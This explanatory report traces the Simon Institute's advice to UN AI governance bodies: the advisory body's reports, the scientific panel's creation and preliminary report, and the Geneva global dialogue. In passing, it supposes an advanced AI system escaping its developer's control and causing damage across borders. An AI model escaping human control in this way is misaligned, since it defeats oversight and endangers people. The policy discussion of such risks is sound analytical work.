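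The members warned that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, their response may come too late, and they suggested that experts keep watch in the meantime. The scientific panel could commission research on the question. But the members did not say how anyone would measure these thresholds or who would declare that AI had crossed one, and they left member states to decide whether to begin. The interim report estimated that enforcement and verification would take more than three years to set up, so a government that takes the warning seriously would have to start well before the evidence is conclusive.

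The final report does not propose an inspectorate, and the institute had not asked for one in 2023. The institute had, however, criticised the Compact's zero draft for not specifying where countries would make decisions about AI, and the final report largely fails to specify this too.

### How others received the reports

There is no known account of what the institute wrote about the interim report, and no known commentary by the institute on the final report, so any claim about whether it was satisfied would be a guess.

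Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* welcomed the call for regulation in the public interest but found the five principles very general and said they needed more detail before the UN could use them. The advisory body reported that many stakeholders had also asked for action plans and clearer guidelines. The first report was vague because the members had meant to begin with functions and leave institutions for later. The seven recommendations partly address that vagueness, but the members did not rewrite the principles.

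Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) also noted that the principles had stayed the same. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that works on digital policy, had welcomed the advisory body as a chance for the UN to lead coordination in a fractured field. It had supported the members' work throughout, so it wasn't a detached reviewer. Earlier that year, Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), a European centre for non-profit law, had assessed ways of governing AI from a human rights perspective, with a chapter on the institutional functions. Groups like these probably liked the final report more than people worried about advanced AI did. The principle on human rights and international law drew the strongest support of the five in the consultations.

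### A match is not evidence of influence

Many groups wanted the same things as the institute. Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024), its comment to the advisory body, covered incidents and the testing of dangerous capabilities. The UN University paper *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* offered guidance to the planned body in September 2023 and argued that existing institutions were insufficient for such models. The advisory body's members wrote that they drew their list of tasks from published research and a comparison of nine existing initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's rules for AI services. Training, standards and expert assessment are also common UN remedies, so the body might well have proposed them even if the institute had never existed.

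The final report's annexes don't show whether the institute took part in the consultations. Annex C lists consultation events in 2024 but doesn't name the institute. Annex D lists 19 deep-dive sessions by topic and date, without participants, so institute staff could have been among the more than 500 experts who took part. None of the sessions had advanced AI or loss of control as its stated topic. The closest was probably the 1 May session on open source and the direction of the technology.

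## What did the institute advise on the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and what was built?

Two of the advisory body's seven recommendations became UN institutions within two years. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the dialogue met in Geneva the following week. The Simon Institute worked on the design of both during 2025, but much less is known about what it recommended than about what governments built.

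### From the Compact to a resolution

Heads of state committed to the scientific panel and the global dialogue when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, but they left most of the details open, including who would choose the experts. The President of the General Assembly then asked the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead talks on the terms, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

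The talks began on 17 January 2025. According to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, outside organisations could send written comments from 1 to 21 February and attend a consultation on 18 February. The ambassadors issued a zero draft of the resolution on 19 March. After an information session for outside groups on 2 April, the timetable lists only readings and revisions of the text, presumably among diplomats. An outside group that objected to the third revision in June would have needed a diplomat to raise the point.

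The zero draft gave the panel a very wide remit. Under the clause, which the International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2025), quoted in its comments, the panel would assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI and identify biases in models and gaps in countries' capacity. The clause did not single out advanced AI.

Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the bloc of developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Keeping the panel independent of big technology companies was much less controversial. The developing countries had a reasonable case, since a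 government that helped choose the experts may find it harder to dismiss their findings, but it may also find it easier to pressure those experts.

On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out a fourth revision under the "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before the deadline. Governments had until one o'clock the next afternoon to object. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August, more than five weeks later.

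The resulting panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Each year they assess the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI from existing research rather than doing their own. They therefore depend on what companies, governments and academics choose to publish, and may never learn of an alarming test result that a developer keeps to itself.

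### What is known of the institute's advice

According to Digital Watch, in 2025 the institute wrote a report on "structural considerations" for the panel and the dialogue, gave recommendations on their design, and ran workshops to support the negotiations. The workshops may have mattered most, because the timetable left few opportunities for written comments.

The profile doesn't describe the recommendations. It doesn't indicate whether the institute sided with the developing countries on nominations or wanted a special unit for advanced AI. It dates from 2025, before either body had met, so it can't include the institute's view of the results.

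*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, also links the institute to people who were thinking about these questions. Its 30 authors include Max Stauffer, the institute's co-founder, researchers from Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. But the paper is about the AI summits that governments have hosted in turn, which are separate from the UN meetings, and Stauffer was only one of many authors, so it gives little evidence of what the institute wanted from the UN.

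In its 2024 response to the Compact's zero draft, the institute wanted governments to treat advanced AI separately from narrow AI and to specify where they would make decisions. The resolution instead gave the panel all of AI to assess and created the dialogue as a place for discussion, without specifying where governments would decide. The institute's 2024 position suggests that this outcome would have disappointed it, though it may have changed its mind or decided that a weaker panel was worth having.

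### Can one panel be both broad and fast?

The panel was hard to design mainly because it had to meet two conflicting requirements. It needed the trust of governments with very different interests, which takes wide membership and a lot of consultation. It also had to keep up with advanced AI, which changes within months and which relatively few people understand in depth.

The Carnegie Endowment and Oxford researchers had worked on this problem in 2024, before the UN negotiations began. They pointed out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to rivalry between states. Including more countries would make an assessment slower. They proposed leaving advanced AI to a separate report by independent scientists.

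The UN's experience supports the worry about speed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years for each round of assessment, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three. A six-year assessment of AI that began in 2019 would have planned its chapters three years before ChatGPT came out. But long rounds give outside experts time to review the drafts thoroughly, which is a large part of why people trust the results.

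A separate report on advanced AI has drawbacks too. If scientists from a few rich countries write it, other governments may ignore it. Two reports can also disagree, and a government that dislikes one can quote the other. The specialists might all choose to work on the separate report, leaving the UN panel with too little technical knowledge to judge what it reads.

In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a way to do both jobs within one panel. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* drew on lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. An advisory council of member states would give the panel legitimacy, and a committee of experts would provide the science. Working groups would report every six months, in addition to the annual report that the zero draft required.

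The Oxford researchers also wanted the panel to draw on companies' knowledge. They proposed an advisory council for industry, which would keep the panel up to date on new risks and trends, and another for civil society. Each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. Involving industry makes sense for advanced AI because the people who train the largest models usually see a new capability or failure first. They also have a financial interest in how the panel describes it, which is presumably why the proposal capped their number.

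The council of governments is the weak point. If its members could argue over each sentence of the annual report, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries, the panel would lose much of the speed that the working groups were meant to provide. The half-yearly reports might avoid this delay, but only if governments agreed not to interfere with them.

The resolution's design is simpler. The panel consists of individuals, and governments have their main say when the General Assembly appoints its members. A yearly report is far quicker than anything the IPCC does, but its review is shorter.

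Something like the Carnegie arrangement has also come about without UN planning. Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the International AI Safety Report, the assessment of advanced AI that Britain commissioned. That should make it easy for the panel to use that report's findings, but it also means governments get less of a second opinion than two separate reports would seem to offer.

The institute's 2024 request for separate treatment of advanced AI would fit the Carnegie plan and a dedicated working group inside the UN panel equally well, so it doesn't show which design the institute preferred.

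### The panel's first report

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. About one in 65 got a seat, a smaller share than for the advisory body. The UN's *Panel Members* shows that the 40 members come from all five UN regions and from universities, companies, civil society, governments and technical organisations. Some are experts in the core technology and others in its applications, safety, ethics or effects on policy. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

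The members first met online, and Guterres welcomed them soon after returning from the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). That left them little more than four months to produce something for the Geneva meeting. They called the result preliminary, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

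The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and disagree about AI. According to a UN press release, the findings fall into seven domains, the first covering AI science and recent advances. The central warning on advanced AI is that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities.

The Next Web (2026) highlighted the panel's related finding that the companies building AI still run many of the safety assessments themselves. The panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide, which are often inconsistent and which hardly anyone has tested for effectiveness. It called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. The Simon Institute had made similar proposals in 2023, for independent auditors and interoperable safety standards. But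 the panel can only recommend such measures, since it has no power to make rules or examine a company's models.

In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Global Observatory, 2025), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led research for the advisory body, wrote about how the panel might measure risk. The panel would need a method it could repeat every year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether AI policies were reducing the risks. This would be difficult because one database at MIT already lists 1,600 risks.

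Fournier-Tombs described four methods that the UN uses in other fields:

- The UN assesses a risk for the whole world, as the IPCC does.
- The UN assesses each country, as food-security monitors do when they look for signs of famine.
- Countries assess themselves and report to the UN, as they do on epidemics.
- The UN publishes data and leaves countries to analyse it.

According to the article, the panel would start with a global assessment and perhaps move on to national ones, since countries differ in how much AI they use and how much risk they will accept. Fournier-Tombs reasoned that a country that has adopted little AI faces little risk from it. This isn't true of loss of control, because a system that escaped its developer's control in one country could do damage in another that had never adopted it. For advanced AI, the panel should probably keep to a global assessment.

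The famine monitors grade food insecurity on a five-point scale, and intervention can begin once a country passes a set level. A similar scale for AI capabilities would turn the institute's request for red lines into something governments could act on. It would be much harder to build, though, because experts have not agreed on what to measure for loss of control, whereas famine monitors can survey households to find out whether people are eating.

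### Independence and duplication

The first detailed criticism of the preliminary report came within a week. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that the report leaves unclear what the panel means by independence and how it secures it. They were concerned about funding and members' declarations of interest. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not opposed to UN involvement in AI.

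A week before the criticism appeared, the UN had stated in a press release that the members were independent of any government, company or institution. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to demonstrate that independence, and the press release only asserted it. They had a point even without evidence of interference. Many people who understand advanced AI well have worked for its developers or taken money from them, so a panel with real expertise will always have some conflicts of interest. Publishing these in full, along with the panel's sources of money, would let readers judge for themselves.

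Another objection was to the UN's broader approach to AI. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, in Tech Policy Press, welcomed the report's recognition that power over AI is becoming more concentrated, but argued that the UN's approach makes this worse.

Duplication had been a concern since the negotiations, when the ICC raised the overlap with existing work in its comments on the zero draft. By July 2026 there was more such work. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a co-leader of the dialogue's session on safe and trustworthy AI listed a British-funded safety report, a set of research priorities agreed in Singapore, and a forthcoming safety report from the Global South. These had developed largely in isolation, and the co-leader hoped the dialogue in Geneva would begin to connect them. Some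 repetition is useful, because a finding is more believable when separate groups reach it. But a small country's mission in Geneva may have one person covering AI and several other subjects, and that person will not read four long reports.

### The first dialogue in Geneva

Governments, companies and civil society groups met for the global dialogue at Geneva's Palexpo on 6 and 7 July 2026, with diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The UN (2026) described the dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. More than 170 countries sent representatives, and over 4,200 people took part, according to the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026).

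The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gave the panel an hour to present its report straight after the opening ceremony. Governments then had two hours, and other participants one, to discuss "harnessing the benefits of AI for all". Parallel sessions in the afternoon covered subjects such as AI's social and economic effects and the divide between countries. Presenting the report first made sense, since the panel's evidence was supposed to inform the discussion, but delegates had had only five days to read it.

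Much of the discussion was about inequality between countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that participants discussed the risks of a widening gap, with advanced chips, computing power and AI capabilities concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw the meeting as a rare opportunity as other avenues for international cooperation were narrowing fast.

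The dialogue also competed with other forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places it in a six-week period in which the G7, a group of rich democracies, invited the heads of frontier AI companies to meet its leaders at Évian in France. A G7 leader could ask one of those companies for a promise there without waiting for 170 countries to agree. China also has its own ambitions for international AI institutions. After Geneva, governments could discuss AI in several forums but had not agreed on one for making decisions.
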